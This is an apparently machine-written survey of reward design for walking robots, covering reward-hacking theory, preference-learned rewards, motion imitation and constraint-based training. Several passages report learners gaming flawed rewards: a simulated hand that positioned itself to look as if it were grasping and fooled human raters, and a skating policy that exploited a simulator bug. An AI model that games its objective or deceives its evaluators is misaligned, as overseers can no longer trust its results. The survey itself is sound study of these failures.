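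The experts also tended to score each situation by how good it looked on its own, although a learner maximises the sum of the scores. For example, a designer might give 0.5 per step for standing, since standing is better than lying down, and 10 for reaching the far side of the room, which ends the episode. Each number looks reasonable, but after 21 steps a robot that only stands has earned more than one that went straight across. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites the study as evidence that designing rewards by trial and error is laborious and error-prone even for experts.

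In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues treated the gap between reward and intention, which they called reward hacking, as a safety problem. They worried about what a more capable system might do with a badly written objective outside a game or simulator. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), turned this problem into a set of small test worlds. Each world has a reward, which the program learns from, and a separate performance score, which it never receives. A program fails the test if its reward is high but its performance score is low.

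### A definition and a theorem

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a program can safely maximise a substitute for what the designer wants. They call the substitute the *proxy* and the real goal the *true reward*. The two are *hackable*, for a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

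where J is the average return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Suppose the designer wants a robot to walk as far as possible but rewards only its average uprightness.

| Behaviour | Uprightness (proxy) | Metres walked (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on the floor | 0 | 0 |
| Walking with a 20° lean | 0.94 | 10 |
| Standing still | 1 | 0 |

A robot that gets up off the floor and starts walking improves in both uprightness and distance. If it then stops and straightens its back, its uprightness rises by 0.06 but its distance falls from 10 metres to zero. These two rewards are hackable because switching from walking to standing raises one and lowers the other.

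A cruder proxy, which gives the robot 1 for an episode on its feet and 0 for one on the floor, looks safer. Suppose the only possible behaviours are lying down (0 metres), shuffling (4 metres) and walking (10 metres). The proxy gives shuffling and walking the same reward, but it never ranks two behaviours in the wrong order, so it is unhackable for these three.

This changes if the robot may choose at random. Suppose it tosses a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to walk or lie down. On average it scores 0.5 on the proxy and covers 5 metres. Shuffling scores 1 and covers 4 metres, so it ranks higher on the proxy even though the robot travels less far.

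A robot that walks in 40% of episodes and lies down in the rest covers the same average distance as one that always shuffles. To match the shuffling robot's proxy score, it would have to walk in every episode. If it walks in more than 40% of episodes but not all of them, it covers more ground than the shuffling robot but gets a lower proxy score. To rule out such mixtures, the percentage of walking needed to match shuffling would have to be the same for distance and for the proxy, and likewise for every other behaviour. If the percentages are always equal, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order.

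Skalse and colleagues proved that the result also holds for policies that choose each action at random without an initial coin toss. Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to its own. Two rewards that are unhackable on such a set must rank its policies identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same value. Leaving out policies with a low proxy score doesn't avoid this result, nor does keeping only policies that are almost free of randomness. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, which a real robot doesn't have.

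Potential-based shaping passes this strict test because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An ordinary reward term for staying upright fails, however small its weight, because it can reverse the order of two gaits that cover almost the same distance if the slightly slower one is more upright.

Useful proxies always exist for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave out details that together matter less than any single detail that remains.

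Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of policies even if no training run would move from one to the other. It also counts harmless cases in which an elaborate behaviour would please the designer but score low on the proxy. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking for a particular trained policy. The definition requires a *base policy*, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. If the base policy is the leaning walk, the robot that learned to stand still has hacked its reward, because it went from covering 10 metres to none. If the base policy is lying on the floor, it hasn't, because it covers no less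 ground than before. The definition ignores small, harmless disagreements between the two rewards, but whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of base policy.

### Do better learners exploit a flawed reward more?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that a better algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one can end up closer to what the designer wanted. If so, a reward that works today may fail when somebody improves the training method. Skalse and colleagues mention a 2021 case in which HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to cartwheel after researchers improved its training. It beat earlier results by so much that the simulator broke down.

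Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the learner's ability in four ways: how large its model was, how finely it could choose its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable learners often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In some cases, once the learner passed a certain level of ability, it switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward dropped sharply, so good results just below that level would have given no warning.

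Skalse and colleagues counted reward hacking in 5 of the 9 settings that Pan and colleagues tried. Pan's team made the rewards flawed on purpose, so the count doesn't estimate how often reward hacking happens in ordinary work. The other 4 settings show that a learner can train on a flawed reward without doing worse on the true one.

Later evidence on moving bodies is limited and mixed. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, deeper networks made the humanoid better at reaching its target but did not change how well it stayed there. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* hypothesises that the gap between score and natural movement will widen as automated methods of writing rewards improve. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that propose limiting how hard a system optimises a reward that might be wrong.

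### Ordinary bugs or a basic limit

One can read these cases as ordinary bugs. Designers usually found the problem by watching the result, and many fixes were small. Because everything happened in simulation, the failures wasted little more than time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* calls the simulator exploits "unintended debugging", since they reveal errors that the researchers would want to know about. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that, with some care, people had so far usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

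Others see a basic limit to written objectives. Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task will almost always conflict somewhere with the wider set of things people care about. They recommend checking a trained policy before use and suggest considering methods that don't maximise a reward, such as imitation. Krakovna and colleagues expect designers to make wrong assumptions more often as tasks become too complex to think through in every detail.

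The theorem supports this second view less than it seems to. Nearly every practical reward is hackable under the theorem, including the ones that have produced good walking robots, so it can't explain why some rewards fail and others don't. It does show that the reward alone can't guarantee safety unless it ranks policies exactly as the designer would.

The collected cases can't settle the question either. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Such collections also include only failures that somebody noticed and understood. This selection makes failures look more common and easier to repair than they are.

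Some evidence goes against the idea that these are ordinary bugs. If they are, a corrected reward should keep working when somebody trains a larger network, changes the algorithm or modifies the robot, and designers should need fewer corrections over time. But Krcah's corrected measure failed in a new way, and Booth and colleagues found rewards that suited only one algorithm. Flaws can also persist in published rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a standard humanoid benchmark still gives high scores for rocking in place.

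Those who see a basic limit in reward design need to show that failures continue even when competent designers watch the results and make corrections, or that the failures go unnoticed until the robot is in use. Pan and colleagues' experiments provide only part of this evidence, because each learner trained on a fixed reward that nobody was trying to repair. A more decisive experiment would give designers a series of increasingly capable learners, let them correct the reward after each one, and count the corrections still needed at the end.

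### Telling a clever skill from gaming

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised expert players with a pivotal move, the 37th in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and the flipped brick at the other. They write that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. A researcher who only wants to know how well an algorithm maximises a score would see the flipped brick as a good sign.

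Physics provides a partial test of whether a movement is wrong, since one that works only because of a simulator error is useless on a real robot, whatever its designer intended. But this test misses most badly chosen rewards, because the movements they produce, such as turning over a brick or toppling a tower, are also physically possible. The movement alone doesn't show whether the robot has failed either. A walker that bends its torso to horizontal has learned a skill if there is a low platform in its way, but has probably failed if its designer wanted it to carry a tray.

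A separate score like the one Leike and colleagues use still depends on somebody's intention, but it is closer to an objective test because the designer has to write it down before seeing what the robot does. If Krcah had decided in advance to count height only while the whole body was off the ground, his towers would have scored zero and his falling poles probably very little. He would not have had to watch them and decide afterwards whether they were jumping. But the designer must not use the score to train policies or choose between them, because it may have gaps of its own.

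## From 2017: rewards taken from human judgement and recorded motion

Krcah could see that his creatures were falling over, although his formula scored them as good jumpers. People can often recognise good movement without being able to write a formula for it. Since 2017, researchers have used this ability to train a model that predicts which of two movements a person would prefer, and have used the model's output as the reward. They have also rewarded robots for moving like a recorded person or animal, so nobody has to describe the movement.

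### A reward learned from choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on people's choices between short clips. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy practised, and an ordinary learning algorithm raised its return under the current reward model.
2. The program showed a person two clips from this practice, each lasting about 1.5 seconds. The person picked the better one, called a tie or skipped the pair.
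3. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the choices.

The reward model gives a number to every time step and adds these numbers up over each clip. If the totals for two clips are A and B, then

chance that the person prefers the first clip = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

Two clips with equal total rewards each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the clip with the higher total a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Chess ratings similarly turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. When the person picks the clip with the lower total, training raises the rewards in that clip and lowers them in the other. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the effect of a careless choice.

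Choices between clips of the same length can't determine the size of an alive bonus. Adding 5 to the reward for every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. The missing constant would matter if episodes ended at a fall, but Christiano and colleagues made all episodes equally long. The reason they gave was that ending an episode at a fall would have revealed part of the task to the learner. They replaced termination with a penalty, which the reward model had to learn from the choices.

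### A backflip from 900 choices

With this method, the one-legged Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and flip again. Training it took about 900 choices, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour. The clips add up to about 45 minutes of movement, whereas the policy trained for about 70 simulated hours.

For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives as code:

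reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The robot did flip, but much less elegantly. The formula has no term for landing well or for how the flip looks. Still, the comparison relies on two videos and the taste of the people who had made the choices, so it is stronger evidence that learning from human choices saved effort than that it improved the movement.

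Christiano and colleagues also tested the method on eight standard robotics tasks, where 700 choices gave results close to those from each task's own reward. In the Ant task, they told people to prefer a robot that was upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. People's choices led to better results than choices computed from the task's reward, although that reward already included a bonus for staying upright. One possible reason is that the instruction put posture strictly before speed, while the task's reward was a weighted sum, in which enough speed can make up for bad posture. The human result comes from a single training run, so chance may also have contributed.

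The reward model can only learn what people notice in the clips. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and people approved. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This corrected that mistake, but any human or automated judge that relies on video can miss what the camera doesn't show.

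The model can also become unreliable as the policy changes. If people stop giving feedback early in training, the policy will still reach new situations that nobody has judged, and the model may overestimate their reward. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) gives an example from the video game Pong, in which the program learned to hit the ball back and forth forever instead of winning the point. People can mark such behaviour down if they keep giving feedback.

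### Rewarding closeness to a recording

A recording of a backflip contains far more detail than 900 choices, since it gives the position of every joint at every moment. But it doesn't contain the motor commands, so the learner still has to work out how to produce the movement.

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, used recordings of human actors that mostly lasted a few seconds. At each step, the program compares the simulated body with the matching frame of the recording. The policy also receives a number that tells it how far through the recording it should be. The reward is

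reward = 0.7 × imitation + 0.3 × task

imitation = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × joint speed + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass

The task term might reward hitting a target. Each part of the imitation term has the form exp(−k × squared error), so it is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows. For hands and feet, k is 40, so that part of the term falls to 0.67 if one foot is 10 centimetres out of place and to 0.03 if it is 30 centimetres out.

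The recording determines when the body should be upright, so the reward has no separate term for staying upright. The same formula can therefore reward walking, crawling and a headspin.

### Starting in the middle of the movement

Rewarding a learner for matching a recording isn't enough to teach it a backflip. If it always starts from the first frame, it has to jump before it can practise landing. Until it can land, a real jump ends in a crash and earns less than staying on the ground, so training does little to reinforce jumping.

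Peng and colleagues therefore started each episode at a random moment in the recording. Some episodes began in mid-air, with the body already turning, so the learner could practise the landing before it had learned to take off. Popov's team had used similar starting points for stacking bricks, but took them from a policy that could already do the task rather than from a recording.

The researchers also ended an episode when the torso, the head or certain other body parts touched the ground. The table gives each policy's score as a share of the highest possible return. All tests began from the same pose and continued after a fall.

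| Skill | Random starts and termination | Termination only | Random starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Spinning kick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Without termination, some characters fell over and mimed the movements while lying on the ground. A fallen body can still match many of the recorded joint angles, and three-quarters of the imitation reward comes from pose and joint speed.

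The scores understate the importance of random starts. The backflip policy trained without them scored 0.73 but never did a flip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright throughout. Closeness to a recording is therefore also a proxy, and a policy can score well on it while leaving out the one part of the movement that the designer wanted. Most of these figures come from single training runs, although the researchers saw consistent behaviour when they repeated runs.

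### A classifier that scores style

DeepMimic's reward compares the body with one particular frame of a recording, so when there are many recordings, something has to decide whether the robot should now be matching a walk, a run or a turn. *AMP* (adversarial motion priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) removed this decision by rewarding movement that looks as if it could have come from any of the recordings.

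A second neural network, the *classifier*, sees the body at two successive moments. It learns to output 1 if the pair comes from a recording and −1 if it comes from the policy. Its output D sets the style reward:

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

This gives 1 when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. The total reward weights style and task equally. As the policy improves, the classifier trains on its new movements and learns to detect smaller differences from the recordings. If the movements became identical to the recordings, the classifier's best output would be 0, halfway between its two targets, and the style reward would be 0.75 per step.

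A humanoid trained with 56 clips of walking, jogging and running learned to walk at about 1 metre per second, jog at 2.5 and run at 4.5, without being told which gait to use at which speed. In another test, the clips showed people either walking or punching. The humanoid learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although none of the clips showed that sequence.

The classifier is more flexible but usually follows a recording less closely. When Peng and colleagues compared it with DeepMimic's frame-by-frame reward on 20 single movements, DeepMimic stayed closer to the recording in 18. When training on a front flip with the classifier, the humanoid sometimes learned to shuffle forwards to avoid falling. A style reward that is never negative acts as an alive bonus, so shuffling probably earned a little reward on every step, while a failed flip ended the episode. Frame-by-frame tracking can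 discourage this by ending an episode when the body strays too far from the recording. The classifier method can't use this check because it has no particular frame to measure the distance from.

*HuMBLE*, an October 2026 study of human-like walking, also argues against adversarial rewards. It says that training a policy and a classifier against each other is sensitive to settings such as the reward scale, and gives designers only indirect control over the resulting movement.

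### Why the survival reward remains

Two studies from 2026 returned to tracking recordings directly. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) trained a single policy for the Unitree G1 on 102 million frames of motion, about 570 hours. *HuMBLE* used about three hours of recorded walking and running, and its policies control the G1 and two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas.

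Both still include a constant survival reward. In the July study, it has a weight of 1.0, as does each of the four terms for matching the body's position, rotation, speed and rate of turning. A fifth tracking term, for height, has a weight of 0.5. A robot that follows the recording perfectly therefore earns 4.5 per step for tracking and 1 for survival.

An episode here ends when any part of the robot is more than half a metre from its recorded position, and the next one starts from the frame that follows. "Survival" therefore means staying close to the recording rather than staying upright. If the recording shows somebody lying down, the robot has to lie down too to keep its survival reward.

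The extra reward for survival helps offset the penalties when the robot tracks the motion badly. The tracking rewards are never negative, so they already favour continuing, but they shrink as the errors grow. The position reward is exp(−error²/0.09), which is 0.37 when every part is 0.3 metres out of place and 0.11 at 0.45 metres. The penalties don't shrink in the same way. Zeng and colleagues subtract 0.1 times the squared change in the commands from one step to the next, summed over the G1's 29 joints. If exploration adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to each command, the noise adds about 0.93 per step to this penalty on average, slightly less than a survival reward of 1.

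The survival reward is therefore probably there, as in *HuMBLE*, to stop the robot from gaining by ending the episode early. For the July study, this is an inference from the weights, and it doesn't cover every case, since a joint beyond its limit incurs a penalty of 10 per step. The survival reward probably matters most when tracking is poor, such as early in training or after a hard push.

### Natural movement and freedom to search

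Training on recorded human motion visibly changes how a robot walks. *HuMBLE* compares its policy on the Atlas R1 with one trained for speed and balance without human data. Under the *HuMBLE* policy, the robot swung its arms in time with its legs, straightened its knees and rolled each foot from heel to toe, which made its steps quieter. In simulation, the two policies were similarly good at following most commands and recovering from pushes. The paper argues that familiar movement also helps people nearby anticipate what a robot will do.

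The main objection is that a robot rewarded for resembling recordings may never find better movements that are missing from them. When Peng and colleagues gave the classifier only recordings of walking, the humanoid never learned to run, even when the task required it. It scored 0.46 on the task, compared with 0.90 when the classifier had recordings of the full set of gaits. Larger collections don't fully solve this, because a policy trained with a classifier may copy a few recorded movements and ignore others that would suit the task better. *HuMBLE*'s policy took longer to reach high speeds than the policy trained without human data, and made its largest errors on commands such as fast diagonal walking, which were rare or absent in the recordings.

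Rewarding imitation reduced performance in one of the DeepMimic experiments, in which Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to hit a target with a ball. It succeeded 75% of the time when it was also rewarded for matching a recorded baseball pitch, and 93% when it was rewarded only for hitting the target. But without the recording, it ran towards the target with the ball in its hand instead of throwing it. This was specification gaming if the designer wanted a throw, but a better solution if the designer wanted the ball to reach the target by any means. Imitation doesn't always reduce performance. In a second task, kicking a target, the recording raised success from 55% to 99%.

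One reply is that recordings leave more freedom than the objection assumes. A DeepMimic character given only a recording of walking straight ahead learned to turn along a winding beam, because the task rewarded progress. A humanoid trained with the classifier on recordings of people getting up learned a roll that none of the recordings showed. It tucked into the roll as it fell forwards, which got it back on its feet sooner.

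Recordings can also widen the range of movements that a learner finds, because a free search often misses good ones. *HuMBLE*'s policy was better than the one without human data at very low speeds, probably because the recordings included small shuffling steps that are hard to discover from a reward for speed alone. Random starts in mid-air likewise let a learner practise states that exploration would almost never reach.

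Designers can also make the robot rely less on the recordings after it has learned from them. *HuMBLE* first trains a policy that is given the full recording, then trains a second to reproduce the first policy's movements from the robot's sensors and a commanded speed and direction. In the last stage, some simulated robots continue to track recordings while others practise arbitrary commands. Before this stage, the robot fell over on some commands that it could follow afterwards.

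More recordings help little unless they add new kinds of movement. Zeng and colleagues found that tripling the amount of motion from one source brought little improvement. Adding other sources made the policy much better at movements from sources it had not been trained on, but hardly changed its results on the original source.

The loss of freedom seems acceptable for a humanoid that is meant to walk and work among people, since people already demonstrate most of the movements it needs. It is harder to justify for a robot with an unusual body or a missing leg, because there may be no suitable recording. An animator can sometimes draw the movement instead, as Peng's team did for a simulated dragon. People can also judge the movement of a body that nobody could imitate by choosing between clips of it, as they did for the one-legged Hopper.

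## From 2019: posture rewards on real legged robots

Many researchers who train walking robots still write the whole reward by hand, although recordings and human choices can spare them from describing a movement. They train in simulation, where falls break nothing, and then run the finished policy on a real robot. *Light-Loco-Parkour* credits Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues, who published in 2019, with an early success on a four-legged robot. They used a neural network to imitate how the real motors respond, which made the simulated robot behave more like the real one.

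### Why the formulas grew

A reward for speed doesn't specify how the robot should move, and a simulated robot can move in ways that would wreck a real one. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot only for moving faster than 1 metre per second and for using little torque. It reached the speed, but in about a third of time steps some part other than a foot hit the ground or another part of the body. Its feet also slid at about 1.1 metres per second while touching the ground, and it did not trot as the researchers wanted.

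The usual fix is to add a penalty for each fault and then tune its weight. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this process, which took nine rounds of training. They had to raise the weight of the penalty for body contact from 1 to 10,000 before the contacts stopped. A penalty for sliding did nothing at a weight of 1. At 10,000 it stopped the sliding but cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78, so they settled on 1,000. A third penalty, for the wrong gait, produced a trot but slightly increased the sliding.

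In five earlier papers on four-legged robots, Kim and colleagues counted between 6 and 14 reward terms. They write that tuning the weights often takes several months. The terms in such rewards fall into five groups:

- Command tracking pays the robot for matching the speed and turning rate that an operator requests.
- Posture terms keep the torso near a set height and angle.
- Effort terms charge for torque or power, and can also determine the gait.
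- Smoothness terms charge for abrupt changes in the commands, which make real motors vibrate.
- Contact terms charge for collisions, sliding feet or feet that barely clear the ground.

Only the command-tracking rewards describe the task. The other groups mostly protect the hardware or make the movement look right. Most of their terms are penalties, so designers often add a survival reward or clip negative total rewards to zero.

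### A reward with 23 terms

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot*, Marot, Bi and colleagues (2026) replaced the feet of a Booster T1 humanoid with children's inline skates. The wheels have no motors, so the robot has to push itself along with the edges of its skates. Its reward is a sum of 23 terms, and the table shows what some of them contribute in a single step.

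| Term | Weight | Example | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the commanded forward speed | 5 | perfect match | +5 |
| Match the commanded turning rate | 5 | perfect match | +5 |
| Wheels roll as fast as the body moves | 6 | perfect match | +6 |
| Lift each foot at the right time | 3 | one foot lifted on time | +3 |
| Survival | 0.05 | any step without a fall | +0.05 |
| Torso tilt | −1 | 20 degrees | −0.12 |
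| Torso height | −10 | 10 cm too low | −0.10 |
| Motor power | −0.002 | 100 watts | −0.20 |
| Change in commands | −1 | all 21 commands change by 0.1 | −0.21 |
| Joint beyond its limit | −4 | one joint | −4 |

The posture penalties here are small compared with the forward-speed reward, which is 5 × exp(−error²/σ). The penalty for a 20-degree lean is 0.12, so leaning that far increases the total reward whenever it raises the forward-speed reward by more than about 2%. If σ is 0.25, for example, a robot that is 0.08 metres per second too slow gains slightly more by correcting its speed than it loses by leaning 20 degrees to do so. The penalties grow roughly with the square of the deviation, so they are tiny for small deviations, such as 0.004 for a torso 2 centimetres too low. This leaves the robot free to crouch and to lean into a push.

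The tilt penalty is only 1 per step even when the torso is horizontal, so it could not keep the robot on its feet by itself. Termination is a much stronger deterrent. A robot that glides as commanded earns about 16 per step from the speed, turning and rolling terms, so with γ = 0.995 it can lose up to 3,200 in future reward by falling. The survival term accounts for only 10 of that. The incentive to stay up therefore comes mainly from the task rewards, while the posture terms influence how the robot stands and moves.

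The high task rewards that the robot would lose by falling may also explain a flaw in its gait. It pushes itself along mainly with one leg, although the researchers tried to enforce symmetry. Marot and colleagues describe this as a local optimum that helps the robot survive, because every shift of weight from one skate to the other risks a fall. If the task rewards do contribute to the flaw, they have the same effect as a large alive bonus.

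The rolling term was needed because, with standard walking rewards, the robot learned to shuffle on its skates. The term equals 6 × exp(−(body speed − wheel speed)²/σ). The next table shows why it helps when the robot is commanded to move straight ahead at 1 metre per second. The table uses σ = 0.25 throughout and leaves out all other terms.

| Behaviour | Forward speed | Turning rate | Rolling | Total without rolling | Total with rolling |
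|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Shuffle at 1 m/s, wheels not turning | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Glide at 1 m/s | 5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Without the rolling term, shuffling earns as much reward as gliding and is less likely to end in a fall. Adding the term makes gliding earn the most, but it also makes standing still earn more than shuffling, because motionless wheels perfectly match a motionless body. A robot that hasn't yet learned to glide may therefore earn the most by ignoring the command and standing still.

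The training schedule probably helps with this. At first, every command was to stand still, and the program introduced a faster skating speed only after the robot had reliably followed a slightly slower one. In a later test, a policy trained without this schedule missed the commanded forward speed by an average of 0.70 metres per second, compared with 0.43 for the final policy.

### From the simulator to the robot

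The simulated skates also had a fault that the policy learned to exploit. Marot and colleagues first modelled the wheels as cylinders. When the robot tilted a skate, the cylinder's sharp edge sank into the floor, and the simulator pushed it out again. The policy used these pushes as free propulsion, much as the evolved soft robots had used a similar error to drift across the ground.

This policy earned high rewards in training. The researchers then tested it in a second simulator, MuJoCo, with wheels of a different shape and commanded speeds of 1 to 2 metres per second. It stayed up for the full 60 seconds in all 100 trials, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only whether the robot stayed upright. But it missed the commanded speed by 1.34 metres per second on average, which means it was hardly moving forward.

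For the final policy, the researchers used spheres as wheels in training and ellipsoids in the second simulator. They assumed that a policy that could skate on both shapes would also work on real wheels. Testing in a second simulator can reveal this kind of exploit without risking a real robot, although the two simulators may share an error.

Researchers also vary the simulated robot during training, a technique called *domain randomisation*. Huang and colleagues changed the mass of the G1's trunk by between −2 and +5 kilograms and delayed its commands by up to a tenth of a second, among other variations. A policy that works across all these versions is more likely to work on the real robot, whose exact properties nobody knows.

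The policy must also work using only the robot's own sensors. The skating policy received noisy readings of joint positions, turning speed and the direction of gravity, but not the robot's forward speed, which its sensors do not measure directly. The robot needs the critic only during training, so the critic could receive exact values for speed, height and outside forces.

The real T1 skated without further training. It accelerated, braked, turned and recovered from pushes, including on uneven floors that it had never encountered in simulation. At 1 metre per second in simulation, skating took about half as much energy per metre as walking. On the real robot, skating was clearly more efficient than walking above roughly 0.6 metres per second. The researchers lacked the space to test the full range of speeds.

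### A limit in place of a price

A weight sets a price for leaning, and the learner pays it whenever leaning earns more. Kim and colleagues replaced most of these prices with limits. They kept three rewards, for following commands, using little torque and moving smoothly, and added 11 *constraints*, which are conditions that the trained policy has to meet. The one for posture is

share of time with the body too low, too high or too tilted ≤ 2.5%

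Other constraints limit an average, such as the average speed at which the feet slide while touching the ground. The designer can set these limits in physical units, which makes them easier to choose than a weight of 100 or 10,000.

To enforce a limit, the program adds a term to the return that it maximises:

log(limit − current value) / t

where t is a constant. The logarithm falls steeply as the value approaches the limit. Under the 2.5% limit, a small increase in bad posture costs 20 times as much for a robot at 2.4% as for one at 0.5%. The constraint is therefore still a price, but one that changes with the robot's behaviour. An untrained robot breaks most of the limits, and a negative number has no logarithm. The program therefore starts with looser limits, slightly above the robot's current values, and tightens them as the robot improves.

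Kim and colleagues trained six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas in simulation. The robots weighed 11 to 135 kilograms, and after training their bodies were outside the permitted range 0.1% to 0.9% of the time. The four-legged robot Raibo was outside it 0.9% of the time, and this stayed at 0.8% or 0.9% when the researchers doubled the reward weight on torque or smoothness. If posture had been a weighted term in the reward, either change would have made it count for less.

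The limits also carried over better from one robot to another. The researchers tuned a conventional 12-term reward for Raibo and used it to train ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently built legs. ANYmal C followed commands poorly and held its hips far from the intended angles. When trained with the limits, it followed commands about as well as Raibo did. A limit on how often the robot leans means the same thing on a different body, while the same penalty formula can produce much larger or smaller numbers.

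In the simple trotting example, training with constraints took three rounds, compared with nine rounds of adjusting weights. It also achieved a higher final speed reward, 0.92 against 0.87. But Kim and colleagues chose the order and size of the adjustments, so the comparison illustrates the difference but doesn't measure how much time a designer would save.

On Raibo, the conventional reward initially led to more accurate speed tracking than the constraints did. This was because one method used an exponential speed reward and the other used a squared error. When both used the exponential, their results were nearly the same.

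Real versions of Raibo and another four-legged robot, Mini-cheetah, walked over stairs, loose planks and slippery slopes. The researchers also trained a robot to crawl under an obstacle by changing the permitted body height and hip angles while keeping the same rewards. Raibo stayed within its limits on joint angle, speed and torque during about 25 minutes of outdoor walking. The figures for height and tilt come only from simulation.

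Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and set the reward to zero. Their robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels. It had to stand up from random leg positions while meeting conditions on its final pose, falls, contact with the floor, leg speed and final tilt. The program maximises a weighted sum of how well the robot meets these conditions, and it adjusts the weights itself. A weight rises while the robot breaks the corresponding limit and falls once the robot is well within it. If the robot keeps ending up tilted, the weight on tilt grows until a level body counts for more than whatever the robot gained by leaning.

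Without a limit on final tilt, the robot finished tilted about 4 degrees sideways and 5 degrees forward or backward. With the limit, both angles fell to about 0.06 degrees, within the 0.6 degrees allowed. The score for reaching the target leg positions fell only slightly, from 0.901 to 0.896. On the real robot, the policy succeeded from all 19 starting poses the researchers tried.

Ishihara and colleagues also wrote five conventional rewards for this task, and none brought the robot to its target pose. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each reward consisted only of a pose term and a fall penalty. They do not claim that no reward would work.

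Limits have weaknesses too. A task such as running as fast as possible has no natural threshold, and Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining constraints with a reward there. A limit on how often something happens can also allow one serious failure. Under a limit of 2.5%, a robot may spend 1.5 seconds of every minute in a bad posture, which is long enough for a fall. A trained robot can also break its limits, as Tachyon 3 did when its body touched the floor 0.6% of the time despite a limit of zero.

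Huang and colleagues kept weights but made them easier to compare. Each of their four critics measures how much better or worse an action turned out than expected, and the program rescales these measurements to vary by the same amount before adding them. This prevents a group of terms with large raw rewards from dominating the total. Training failed with a single critic, possibly because one group did dominate.

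### Rewards for a robot on the ground

Walking robots fall despite these rewards. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition funded by the US Department of Defense, 26 of 46 trials included a fall, and people had to step in after 25 of them. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as a reason to teach robots to get up by themselves.

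An upright term gives a fallen robot poor guidance. Under the squared-sine penalty, raising the torso 10 degrees from horizontal lowers the penalty only from 1 to 0.97. The cosine reward changes more, from 0 to 0.17, but it can discourage a movement the robot needs. He et al. observe that the torso has to tilt down for several seconds before it can tilt up.

Designers therefore often start with height. Spraggett (2025), in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, trained policies for seven simulated humanoids between 0.48 and 0.81 metres tall. The main reward is

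height reward = exp(−10 × (h − 1)²)

where h is the height of the head above the feet. No robot in the set is a metre tall, so h = 1 presumably stands for the robot's full standing height. A second term, exp(−10 × pitch²), rewards a torso that does not lean forwards or backwards, with pitch measured in radians. It switches on only when h is above 0.4.

| Head height h | Height reward | Reward for a vertical torso |
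|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1 |

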